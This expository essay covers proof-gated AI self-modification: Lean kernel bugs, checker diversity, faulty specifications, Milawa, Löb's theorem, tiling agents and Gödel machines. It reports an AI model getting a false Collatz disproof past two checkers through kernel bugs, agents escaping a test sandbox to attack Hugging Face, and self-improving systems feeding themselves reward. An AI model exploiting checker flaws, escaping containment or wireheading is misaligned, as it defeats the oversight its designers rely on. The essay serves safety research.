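The same disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug but had a different one, and the spot that Lean never inspected held an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Another programmer had reported the nanoda bug about a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

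De Moura concludes that a second checker is still a useful defence, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. That seems right, but the protection depends on how different the checkers are. A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. A designer also can't multiply the checkers' failure rates as if the failures were independent, because a search that continues until both checkers accept a proof will tend to find false proofs that both accept.

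AI also helps the people who maintain the kernel. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find the bug that works only from inside the kernel's process. In September, Lean's developers announced that they had fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI reported all three, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two different proofs of a falsehood.

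Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, used to think that people worried too much about kernel bugs. In a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and Mark, he wrote that he had never seen such a bug spoil a piece of work, whereas unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties had spoiled many. His experience was mostly of people trying to prove things they believed. An AI whose changes must pass a gate has an incentive to find anything the gate will accept, so bugs that honest users never run into could matter a great deal. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 Machine Logic post about the Collatz episode, Paulson noted that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too, and that for all he knew somebody would find a "monstrous" one the next day.

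### Axioms that nobody proved

A false axiom does as much damage as an invalid rule, because the kernel accepts it without proof. In a Lean forum discussion, Rute (2025) said that a proof might reasonably take an important earlier result as an axiom if it is too hard to formalise, but that every axiom makes the proof "twice as hard to trust". Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a gate can reject a proof that uses one the designers haven't approved.

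Lean's native_decide tactic, which relies on one of Lean's own axioms, proves a statement by compiling a program, running it and accepting the result. This is fast, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that it requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements this way. The Lean community has since released comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a conservative list of axioms and disallows tactics of this kind.

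The standard axioms of mathematics are a smaller worry. Kang and Kim show that a safety statement proved from them is true as long as the axioms don't contradict each other. Suppose a theory T proves the statement "for every input x and every number of steps s, the program does not violate the policy", but the statement is false. Then the program violates the policy on some particular input after some particular number of steps. Running the program that far would confirm the violation, and if T contains basic arithmetic, it can prove the result of any such finite calculation. T would then prove both that the program never violates the policy and that it does, so T would be inconsistent.

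No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the designer still has to trust that T is consistent. But every safety proof in T relies on this same assumption, and logicians have studied assumptions of this kind for a century. A designer who relies on testing has to assume, for each new program, that the untested inputs are harmless.

### Proving the wrong thing

A specification is the formal statement of what a program or change should do. The kernel checks that the proof establishes this statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the designers intended. Suppose they require that, after any change to the backup AI, "every file on the server has a second copy". A program that deletes every file meets this requirement, because no file is left without a copy. The proof would be correct, and every checker would accept it.

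Definitions can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A rule requiring the free space minus the size of the new backup to be at least 0 would therefore hold for a backup of any size. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* points out that if a proof assistant's definition of integer multiplication is wrong, a theorem that uses it isn't about integer multiplication. Such mistakes occur in practice, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* documents defective formal statements in the benchmarks that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems in Lean.

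Even a good specification describes a model of the machine, and the real machine may be able to do more than the model. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through a package registry. The people who tested the environment had treated the registry as a way to download software packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

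### Faults in everything around the kernel

The software that reports the kernel's verdict can be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes how, in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a search command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Lean normally warns users when a proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step, but in this case the warning didn't appear. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 putting check marks beside a short, bogus proof. The security company traced this to a low-level function for cutting up text, and stressed that the kernel's logic was not at fault. A gate should therefore rely on a separate check of the stored proof rather than on what the screen shows.

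The kernel also depends on the compiler that translates it and the processor that runs it. In principle, a single flipped bit in memory could turn a rejection into an acceptance. There seems to be no published case of a hardware fault leading a prover to accept a false theorem. Repeating the check on a different machine is an easy precaution against accidents.

Some researchers have gone further and verified the checker itself. CakeML is a programming language descended from Milner's ML, and its developers have proved that its compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source program specifies. Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its developers, including the same Ramana Kumar, proved that anything its machine code presents as a theorem follows in the logic. Users therefore don't have to trust the compiler or the kernel's programming, but they still have to trust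 the hardware, the logic, and HOL4, the prover the developers used for the verification. HOL4 belongs to the same family as HOL Light, and its own small kernel is unverified.

Lean has no finished equivalent. Lean4Lean is an attempt to write a Lean kernel in Lean and prove it correct there, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* lists self-referring data types among the last parts that still need formalising. Those are the types behind the false Collatz disproof. The verification so far would not have caught that bug, and it shows how much of the difficulty sits in a few complicated rules. For an AI's rule library, that is a reason to prefer a small, plain logic like HOL Light's, even if proofs in it take longer to write. (Letting a prover replace its own checker raises a further difficulty, because the old checker then has to vouch for the new one.)

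### How far AI-written proofs reach

The best evidence so far that such a strict checker wouldn't reject nearly everything comes from mathematics. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (May 2026) describes papers that pair a readable proof with a Lean proof by AxiomProver, an AI system. Ken Ono, the startup's founding mathematician, said the system had in some cases produced a complete, machine-checked proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours.

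On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on long-standing problems. All ten results came with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reader who trusts Lean therefore does not need to trust the model that found the proofs, but somebody still has to confirm that the ten formal statements express the intended results.

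The release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, among the claims. Mathematicians have not confirmed the claims, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

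About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest depend on prose arguments that people have to read. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a sign error, which is a good argument for formalising the rest. But it would accept a correct proof of a statement that itself had the wrong sign.

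Even with a Lean proof from the collection, specialists need to read the definitions and decide whether the formal statement is the one they care about. For example, one headline result is that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. Kang and Kim report that the catalogue contains Lean declarations for this result but lists its own review status as unchecked. Reviewing a statement takes far less time than checking a long proof, but hundreds of results still require a lot of reading, and an AI that proposed changes to itself every hour would give its designers much more to read.

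Programs are harder than theorems in this respect, because their specifications are longer. The best precedent is seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers proved in Isabelle that the entire program meets its specification. A kernel has a fairly definite job, but a designer who wants every future version of the backup AI to "report its failures honestly" would first have to define an honest report in a formal language.

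## Letting the system add new rules or replace its own checker

A kernel with ten inference rules is easy to trust but slow to work with. An AI that wrote thousands of proofs a day would benefit from more rules and eventually a faster checker. The 2013 proposal allows such additions if they are valid, and the system can prove the validity of some of them itself. It can't do so for a rule that would let it believe whatever it proves. Its designers presumably think that rule is valid, since they gave it the library, but no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove this about itself.

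### Rules that only save time

A derived rule is a new rule whose every use could be expanded into steps of the existing rules. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give a small example, the rule that infers "B or A" from "A or B". Their prover doesn't start with this rule. It does let the user write down "not A or A" for any statement A, and it has a rule called cut, which takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and gives "B or C". These are enough:

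1. A or B. (Given.)
2. Not A or A. (Allowed for any A.)
3. B or A. (Cut, from lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C.)

A new rule that proves only what the old rules already could is safe if they are. Because propositional logic is complete, every valid rule an AI could discover in it is of this kind. In arithmetic, however, a new rule can let the library prove more statements as well as work faster, because Gödel showed that any consistent system with enough arithmetic and a mechanically checkable list of axioms leaves some true statements unproved.

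An LCF-style prover treats a derived rule as a program outside the kernel. Each time it runs, the program calls the kernel for every small step, which is safe but saves the kernel no work. To save work, the kernel has to accept the new step without checking its expansion into small steps, so somebody has to show beforehand that such an expansion always exists.

The designers could also add the rule without proving it sound. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, doubts that this is a principled way to build a reliable system. But he doesn't think it disreputable, because someone who uses a prover to look for flaws in informal reasoning may reach the interesting parts sooner. An AI could use unproven rules in its search, as long as the kernel still checked whatever the search found.

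Proving a rule once may not be worth the trouble. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, report that Harrison found no case where this made an infeasible proof technique feasible, although some of the speed-ups were significant. They add that a later library of this kind for the prover Coq was instrumental in verifying the four-colour theorem.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

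Milawa, a prover by Jared Davis, goes further and lets its users replace the whole proof checker. Its kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp and at first accepts only proofs with every step written out. A command called "switch" installs a new checker, but only if the kernel has already accepted a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim:

*Whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of P, there is a proof of P that the original checker accepts.*

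Suppose the new checker adds the step from "A or B" to "B or A". The user writes a program that turns any such step into the three lines above, then proves that the program's output always has the right conclusion and passes the original checker. After the switch, the kernel accepts the step without running that program.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs compiled code. If the two could differ, an AI could prove the claim for one checker and install another. Milawa therefore gives each ordinary function in its logic a matching Lisp definition and stops users from redefining the kernel's functions.

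Davis wanted a checker that would accept a whole sequence of automated proof search as one step. He found that a fully written-out proof of its fidelity would be impractically large, so he reached it by switching checkers ten times. Level 2 adds 26 derived rules of propositional logic. Later levels add rules for equality, splitting a problem into cases, and rewriting expressions, and Level 11 adds the remaining search tactics. The checker at each level checks the fidelity proof for the next. The proofs for Level 2 alone take up 1.7 GB, and the whole sequence contains 13,563 theorems in 8.4 GB of files.

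Davis and Myreen illustrate the gain by building a proof of the same theorem at each level. The table gives some of their results. Milawa's proofs are made of ordered pairs, so sizes are in millions of pairs.

| Level | Size (millions) | Minutes to build | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,289 | 104 | 524 |
| 4 | 1,117 | 38 | 47 |
| 7 | 222 | 13 | 31 |
| 9 | 129 | 3 | 7 |
| 11 | 27 | under 1 | 3 |

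At Level 1 they gave up after the attempt used more than 25 GB of memory. This looks like the case Harrison couldn't find, in which verified rules make an unworkable proof workable. But Milawa's design was part of the problem. It has to store a proof in full, whereas an LCF-style prover can discard steps as it goes, and proofs in Milawa's very simple logic tend to be long.

None of the switches lets Milawa prove anything new. Every theorem it accepts at Level 11 also has a Level 1 proof, even if nobody could write it out. So Milawa only has to prove that any theorem the new checker accepts has a proof the old one would accept, not that the theorem is true.

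To justify trusting the original checker, Davis and Magnus Myreen used another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel follows it. They also showed that Jitawa, a Lisp system of about 8,200 machine instructions that they built for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly. So no series of commands, including those that switch checkers, can make Milawa accept a false theorem. An AI that tried to install a corrupt checker would fail unless it could exploit the hardware, a mistake in HOL4, or the few hundred lines of unverified code that start Jitawa.

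The fidelity claim doesn't stop an AI from making its checker worse. Davis and Myreen point out that even a checker that rejects every proof would satisfy the claim.

### Löb's theorem

Comparing a new checker with the old one isn't enough if the new one is supposed to prove more. In that case the AI needs to know that what the checker proves is true. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "P has a proof in T". For a particular statement P, the claim that T can be trusted is □P → P, or "if T proves P, then P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 how rarely T can prove it:

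*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only when it can also prove P itself. If T could prove this for every statement P, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The argument needs three facts about proofs, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists among the conditions for the theorem:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P, because checking a finished proof is a calculation and T can carry it out.
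- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because modus ponens joins a proof of P → Q and a proof of P into a proof of Q.
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact again, this time as a theorem of T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method produces a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → P), so L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Let P be "the next change is safe", and suppose T proves □P → P. Then T can continue:

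1. □P → P. (The assumption.)
2. L ↔ (□L → P). (From the construction of L.)
3. □L → □(□L → P). (From line 2, by the first two facts.)
4. □L → (□□L → □P). (From line 3, by the second fact.)
5. □L → □□L. (The third fact.)
6. □L → □P. (From lines 4 and 5.)
7. □L → P. (From lines 6 and 1.)
8. L. (From lines 7 and 2, since line 7 is what L amounts to.)
9. □L. (From line 8, by the first fact.)
10. P. (From lines 7 and 9.)

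Suppose T could prove L, which is the sentence "if L is provable, then P". T could also prove that L is provable, so it could prove P, and by the assumption P would be true. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. T has therefore proved L, and P follows.

These lines don't depend on what the change is, so T could prove "the next change is unsafe" in the same way if it trusted its proofs of that statement. Only the first line is suspect. If P is 0 = 1, line 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", so the theorem also implies that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

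### An agent that must approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examined what this means for an AI that builds successors. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for researchers on the problem, defines a set of properties as tiling if no self-modification will change them when both the agent and its successor have them.

Suppose the backup AI runs a command b only if T proves Good(b), which stands for "running b keeps every file recoverable". It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't go through the successor's commands one by one, because the successor will choose them later, in situations that the AI hasn't foreseen. So it has to argue in general:

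1. If the successor runs b, then T proves Good(b).
2. If T proves Good(b), then Good(b).
3. So every command the successor runs keeps the files recoverable.

The AI can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. But line 2 has the form □P → P, where P is Good(b). By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 only for commands that it can already prove good. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, the AI can't approve the successor, even though it would accept any one of the successor's proofs if it could read it.

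The same difficulty arises even when the AI isn't building a successor. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a post from the early discussions of the problem, an AI considers replacing its deduction engine with a random guesser to save energy. A commenter argued that the AI would keep the engine because it can work out that random choices would usually turn out badly. The poster replied that this doesn't show that the engine is any better. To choose between two boxes, the AI would need to know that if the engine calls box A better, then box A is better, which is again □P → P. The commenter seems right that the AI can reject the guesser in many particular cases, but the AI can't prove in advance that the engine will be right about questions it hasn't considered.

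An obvious workaround is to have each system trust only weaker ones. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P. T₂ extends T₁ with the same axioms about T₁, and so on. This isn't circular, because each system's new axioms state only that the system below it is sound. If arithmetic is sound, all of these systems are.

Each system can prove that the one below it is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. An AI that reasons in T₃ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀, but the chain ends there. If the backup AI starts in T₃₆₅ and replaces itself every night, it reaches T₀ after a year and can't approve another successor. Its logic also gets weaker with each replacement, however much its hardware improves.

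Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the chain of successors. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of systems that continue beyond all the finite levels. The first system beyond them, T_ω, contains the axioms of every Tₙ, so an AI that reasons in it can approve a successor at any finite level, even level one billion. But only finitely many levels remain below that successor. Starting at a higher infinite level doesn't remove the limit, because mathematicians number these levels with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

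### Ways round, and what they cost

The easiest way to avoid the problem is to forbid changes to the part that judges changes. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that installs a new version only with a proof that the version is safe until the next replacement. The system also compares the text of the new version's replacement mechanism with that of its own, and rejects the new version if they differ. The designers prove once, from outside the system, that the mechanism is sound, so no version has to prove its own logic sound. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* preferred this sort of research, with a "fixed meta level" that is still general enough for the AI to become very powerful.

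The drawback is that the AI can never adopt a stronger logic. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a rule library, especially since the fixed mechanism could include something like Milawa's switch command, which would allow a much faster checker without changing which statements are provable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could trust their successors without either a frozen mechanism or a countdown. One of their constructions puts an unspecified whole number, κ, into the language of the theory. The theory has the extra axioms

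κ > 0 → (□P → P with κ − 1 in place of κ),

where □ now means provability in this same theory. Every generation can use exactly the same axioms, so the chain has no fixed last link.

Löb's theorem does not make this theory inconsistent, as a short induction shows. When κ is 0, the extra axioms hold trivially, so the theorems are true if arithmetic is sound. Now suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n. The extra axioms are then true when κ is n + 1, because in that case they require only that the theorems be true for n. So the theorems are true for n + 1, and therefore for every n.

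Since the theorems hold even when κ is 0, the theory can't prove that κ is above 0. An agent that uses the theory can conclude only that its successor is safe for as many further steps as κ allows, and it never learns how many that is. According to the abstract, such methods show that agents can avoid the obstacle, but they "only partially" address the underlying puzzles.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, begins with an assistant that proves theorems for an AI and reports back. The AI can't act on the report that A is provable, because it has permission to act only if A is true. An easy repair is to let it act on □A ("A is provable") as well as on A, so that it needn't go through a proof whose outcome it already knows, but this fails when the AI has shown only that either A is true or A is provable, without knowing which.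 It also fails when the AI needs "every night's backup will be safe" but can prove only that for each night n there is a proof that the backup on night n will be safe.

A consistent theory with enough arithmetic may prove that every instance of a statement has a proof, but it can't always go on to prove the general statement. Weaver's example is the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that this statement has a proof for every n. Either n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, which a finite check confirms, or it does, and then the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could conclude that no number encodes such a proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

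Weaver's solution lets the AI act on statements that are "assertible", meaning that a perfect justification for them exists. J(A) stands for "A is assertible". His axioms include A → J(A) but not J(A) → A, and they allow the step from "J(A(n)) for every n" to J("A(n) for every n"). The system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. J(A) therefore follows if A is either true or provable. The backup AI can also combine its nightly proofs into one assertible statement about every night. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

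An agent of this kind can act on a successor's conclusions but can't infer that they are true. It also can't apply the law that every statement is either true or false to statements involving J. Weaver shows that restoring either principle produces a contradiction, using a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not assertible". The AI can't vouch for the safety of acting on J, so the proof still comes from people who trust the underlying arithmetic.

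Ahrenbach's solution is to drop one of the conditions for Löb's theorem. He works with logics of knowledge and belief, in which □P means that an agent knows or believes P. The most popular of these include or imply □P → □□P, so an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. He shows that these logics break down once agents can consider self-referential sentences. His two "Löb-safe" logics replace this condition with a weaker one. In the stronger of the two, an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P. Line 5 of the proof above then fails.

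Dropping □P → □□P is little use for a rule library, because the condition isn't optional there. If □ means that a checkable proof exists, the system can prove the condition from arithmetic. Ahrenbach's proposal seems to have a problem even as a theory of knowledge. Both of his logics keep the principles that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Let M be a sentence that amounts to "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, M would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know M. But that is M, which is now a theorem, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox in 1960, and it doesn't use □P → □□P. Ahrenbach's logics avoid it only if agents can't form sentences like M, and he argues that realistic agents can.

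### Reflection inside a stronger system

Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), to implement the idea of using a stronger system to justify trust in a weaker one. Their software distinguishes an "outer" HOL, in which the user works, from an "inner" HOL, a formal copy that can be reasoned about in outer HOL. The software proves theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves P, then P".

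Outer HOL needs an extra assumption to do this, and they chose one from set theory, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an infinite size so large that nobody can reach it from smaller sets by taking unions or sets of subsets. The standard axioms of mathematics don't prove that one exists, if they are consistent, but set theorists commonly study the assumption. The argument then goes as follows:

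1. Earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms.
2. The large cardinal supplies one such model.
3. The software adjusts the model until the inner copy of each relevant constant corresponds to the outer original, and proves that P is true in the model exactly when P is true outside it.
4. So if inner HOL proves P, then P.

Most of the work went into step 3, which took about 1,800 lines of program code and 1,000 lines of proof script. The software redoes this step for each statement the user supplies, and the user has to describe the definitions that the statement depends on.

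This reflection rule can't be used twice in a row, because proofs in inner HOL can't assume the large cardinal. If outer HOL assumes two such cardinals, one larger than the other, the rule can cover inner proofs that assume one. In general, covering proofs that assume n cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so the number drops by one with each use of the rule, as in the countdown described earlier.

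To get round the countdown, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented "model polymorphism", which resembles the construction with κ. Return to the operating system that replaces itself, and this time let it change its replacement mechanism too. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and all the versions it permits behave safely for t updates, and let Big(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The first version, v₀, installs a candidate v only with a proof of

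for every t, Big(t) → Safe(t, v).

The reflection principle turns the existence of this proof into the statement Big(t + 1) → Safe(t, v), at the cost of one extra cardinal. But v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it installs is safe for t updates. The designers can therefore conclude

Big(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀),

where the extra update has absorbed the extra cardinal. They still have to verify v₀'s ordinary behaviour separately. Because the conclusion has the same form as the requirement, v can use the same argument about the versions that it installs, and nothing runs down. To get safety for every number of updates, the designers have to assume Big(t) for every t, which they can justify with a still larger object called a Mahlo cardinal.

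The bugs in Lean's kernel suggest that software errors are a bigger risk than the assumption that enormous infinite sets exist, although it is strange for the safety of a file to depend on that assumption.

The implementation was awkward in ways the theory had not predicted. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) attributes this mainly to HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition apply to many types of object. The large-cardinal assumption contains a type variable. When Fallenstein and Kumar tried to reflect a statement that included it, their software required a set to be smaller than itself, so they had to find another way to express the assumption.

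They also had no self-modifying system, only the logical machinery for verifying one. Kumar's team later tried to apply model polymorphism to toy agents in a setting called Botworld. Kumar, interviewed by Creighton (2019) for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would require.

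Milawa rejects any checker that proves more than the original did, even if everything it proves is true. If finished, the extensible version of HOL that Fallenstein and Kumar suggest would accept such a checker, given a proof that its theorems are true. That is closer to what the 2013 proposal requires, since the old library may not be able to derive a valid new rule.

### How much the obstacle matters for real systems

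When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he conceded that it was "very far off" from how a realistic AI would work. The paper uses first-order logic, which is a poor way to describe most of the world outside a computer chip. He defended the approach with an analogy to chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical chess program.

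He also studied proofs in particular because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, an AI that makes a thousand changes has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Proofs don't carry a separate risk of this kind for each change, because they all depend on the same axioms and the same checker.

One participant in the discussion of *Tiling Agents* doubted that work on any single model of AI would matter, because there might be ten billion equally plausible ones. A chess program that tunes its own weights improves itself, and in a sense so does the Chinese economy, but neither has to prove anything about its successor. Yudkowsky answered that he would welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy with the same underlying values, because any formal starting point would let people say exactly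 what it left out.

Another commenter observed that the problem has little bearing on humans, who don't modify themselves much. It also has little bearing on most current AI systems, because they change without first proving that the change is good. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't limit them, but they have no guarantee that their changes are good.

Under the database proposal, the AI may add a reasoning method only after showing that it is valid. Its designers would have built it to be close to the agent in the theorem, so the objection that real agents don't work like that carries less weight than usual. The obstacle might weaken if the AI could settle for high confidence instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under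 which agents that maximise expected utility do tile.

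## Accepting whole-program changes only with a proof

Milawa's kernel installs a new proof checker only after accepting a proof about it. A designer could demand the same for all of an AI's software, including the code that picks its commands. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a design. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its program, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better than continuing unchanged. The 2013 proposal requires new reasoning methods to preserve truth, whereas a Gödel machine requires every change to be useful, so the machine's criterion covers goals as well as beliefs.

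### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any learning algorithm, even a bad one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the machine's software, including the searcher itself. If the backup AI were a Gödel machine, its solver would copy files and test disks while its searcher tried to prove that some other program would do these jobs better.

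The goal takes the form of a utility function. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life at step T:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward that arrives at step t. The initial program also contains the axioms from which the searcher builds its proofs.

| Subject of the axioms | What they would state for the backup AI |
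|---|---|
| Hardware | How each processor instruction changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | A successful restore adds 3 to the total, and every instruction has a cost |
| Environment | The possible ways in which disks fail and users behave, with probabilities |
| Mathematics | The usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and statistics |
| Initial state | The exact contents of the memory at the start, including the software |
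| Utility | The formula for u |

Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text, so the software can contain a description of itself, even though this may seem circular.

The searcher can build proofs only by using six instructions. It can add an axiom, apply a rule such as modus ponens to two earlier lines, delete a line to save space, store a candidate rewrite, and check whether the last line is the required theorem. The sixth instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a theorem, labelled with the time. Schmidhuber includes it because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. The instruction does nothing if the memory might change while it is being read. As in Milner's prover, search code cannot write an arbitrary line into a proof.

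A change then goes through these steps:

1. The searcher stores a candidate c, a program that would overwrite some or all of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof of the "target theorem", which states that, for some time t in the near future, u is higher if the machine runs c at t than if it doesn't.
3. If it finds one, the machine checks that it can still act before t. The delay is necessary because checking takes time, and the machine's memory keeps changing meanwhile.
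4. The machine sets a bit that nothing else can set, waits until t has passed, and hands control to c.

"If it doesn't" includes everything the AI would do otherwise, such as searching for a better candidate. Suppose c would raise the backup AI's expected total to 110 but would also remove the searcher. If the AI can expect 125 by continuing to search, the target theorem is false and the AI doesn't install c. A version of c that keeps the searcher might raise the expected total to 130, because the AI could install it now and still benefit from later discoveries.

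Small changes are often easier to justify than complete redesigns. Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and settle the details later.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the change has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because this comparison is already part of the target theorem.

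The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests because it compares c with whatever the machine's own searcher would find later, not with the best program that exists. A poor searcher would find few good alternatives, so c could meet the guarantee without being a good program.

The searcher Schmidhuber proposes is optimal only up to a constant factor. It tries many proof-writing programs and divides its time among them according to a prior probability, which is lower for longer programs. If a program would find the proof in f steps, the searcher needs roughly f divided by that program's probability steps. With 16 possible instructions, a program 50 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 16⁵⁰, so the search could take about 10⁶⁰ times as long as the program itself. Schmidhuber points out that the machine could later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow searcher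 to find the first replacement.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite raises utility from proving that the new agent can decide questions beyond its available resources. If the proof search, execution and interaction with the environment are all computable from a fixed set of resources, an ordinary program with those resources can simulate the whole series of rewrites. A Gödel machine may therefore become much faster, but it can't decide anything that was uncomputable with the resources it started with.

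A more serious problem for a designer is that consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the backup AI has the axiom "disk 3 never fails", which contradicts none of its other axioms. From this, the AI may be able to prove that deleting all other copies of the files on disk 3 frees space at no risk. It would then install a program that deletes those copies, and the company would lose the files when the disk failed. Kang and Kim could rely on consistency alone because a finite run of the program would expose any false statement of the kind they considered, but no calculation can do this for statements about a disk.

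When disk 3 does fail, the machine reads the failure from its memory and adds it to its proof as a theorem. This contradicts the axiom, so in classical logic the machine can now prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber's remedy is to state such axioms as probabilities, since a failure needn't contradict an axiom that gives it a probability above 0. But the machine can still make bad changes if the probabilities are wrong.

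A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves the change useful by its current one. Schmidhuber concludes that it can't switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards. In this respect it resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. But in the standard example the reward is an input, so a rewrite that let the machine feed itself rewards would count as useful. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports his earlier conclusion that rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity will feed themselves rewards, which he calls "wireheading".

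The design also doesn't permanently protect the proof requirement. Schmidhuber notes that if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher. He argues that later changes can't be destructive, because the proof that justifies a rewrite also covers the changes that rewrite leads to. But such a proof may run into the Löbian obstacle if the successor acts on proofs of its own.

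The machine might never install even a good change. If c would be just as useful a moment later, installing it now is no better than waiting, and the same is true at every later moment. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement. Schmidhuber offers a version of the target theorem that requires only that c be at least as good as continuing, which would let the machine install it. The original version also lets the machine install c if waiting would reduce its reward.

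### Attempts to build one

According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, practical implementations of the Gödel machine did not yet exist and would probably require a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher. MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) is an interview with a member of Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build one.

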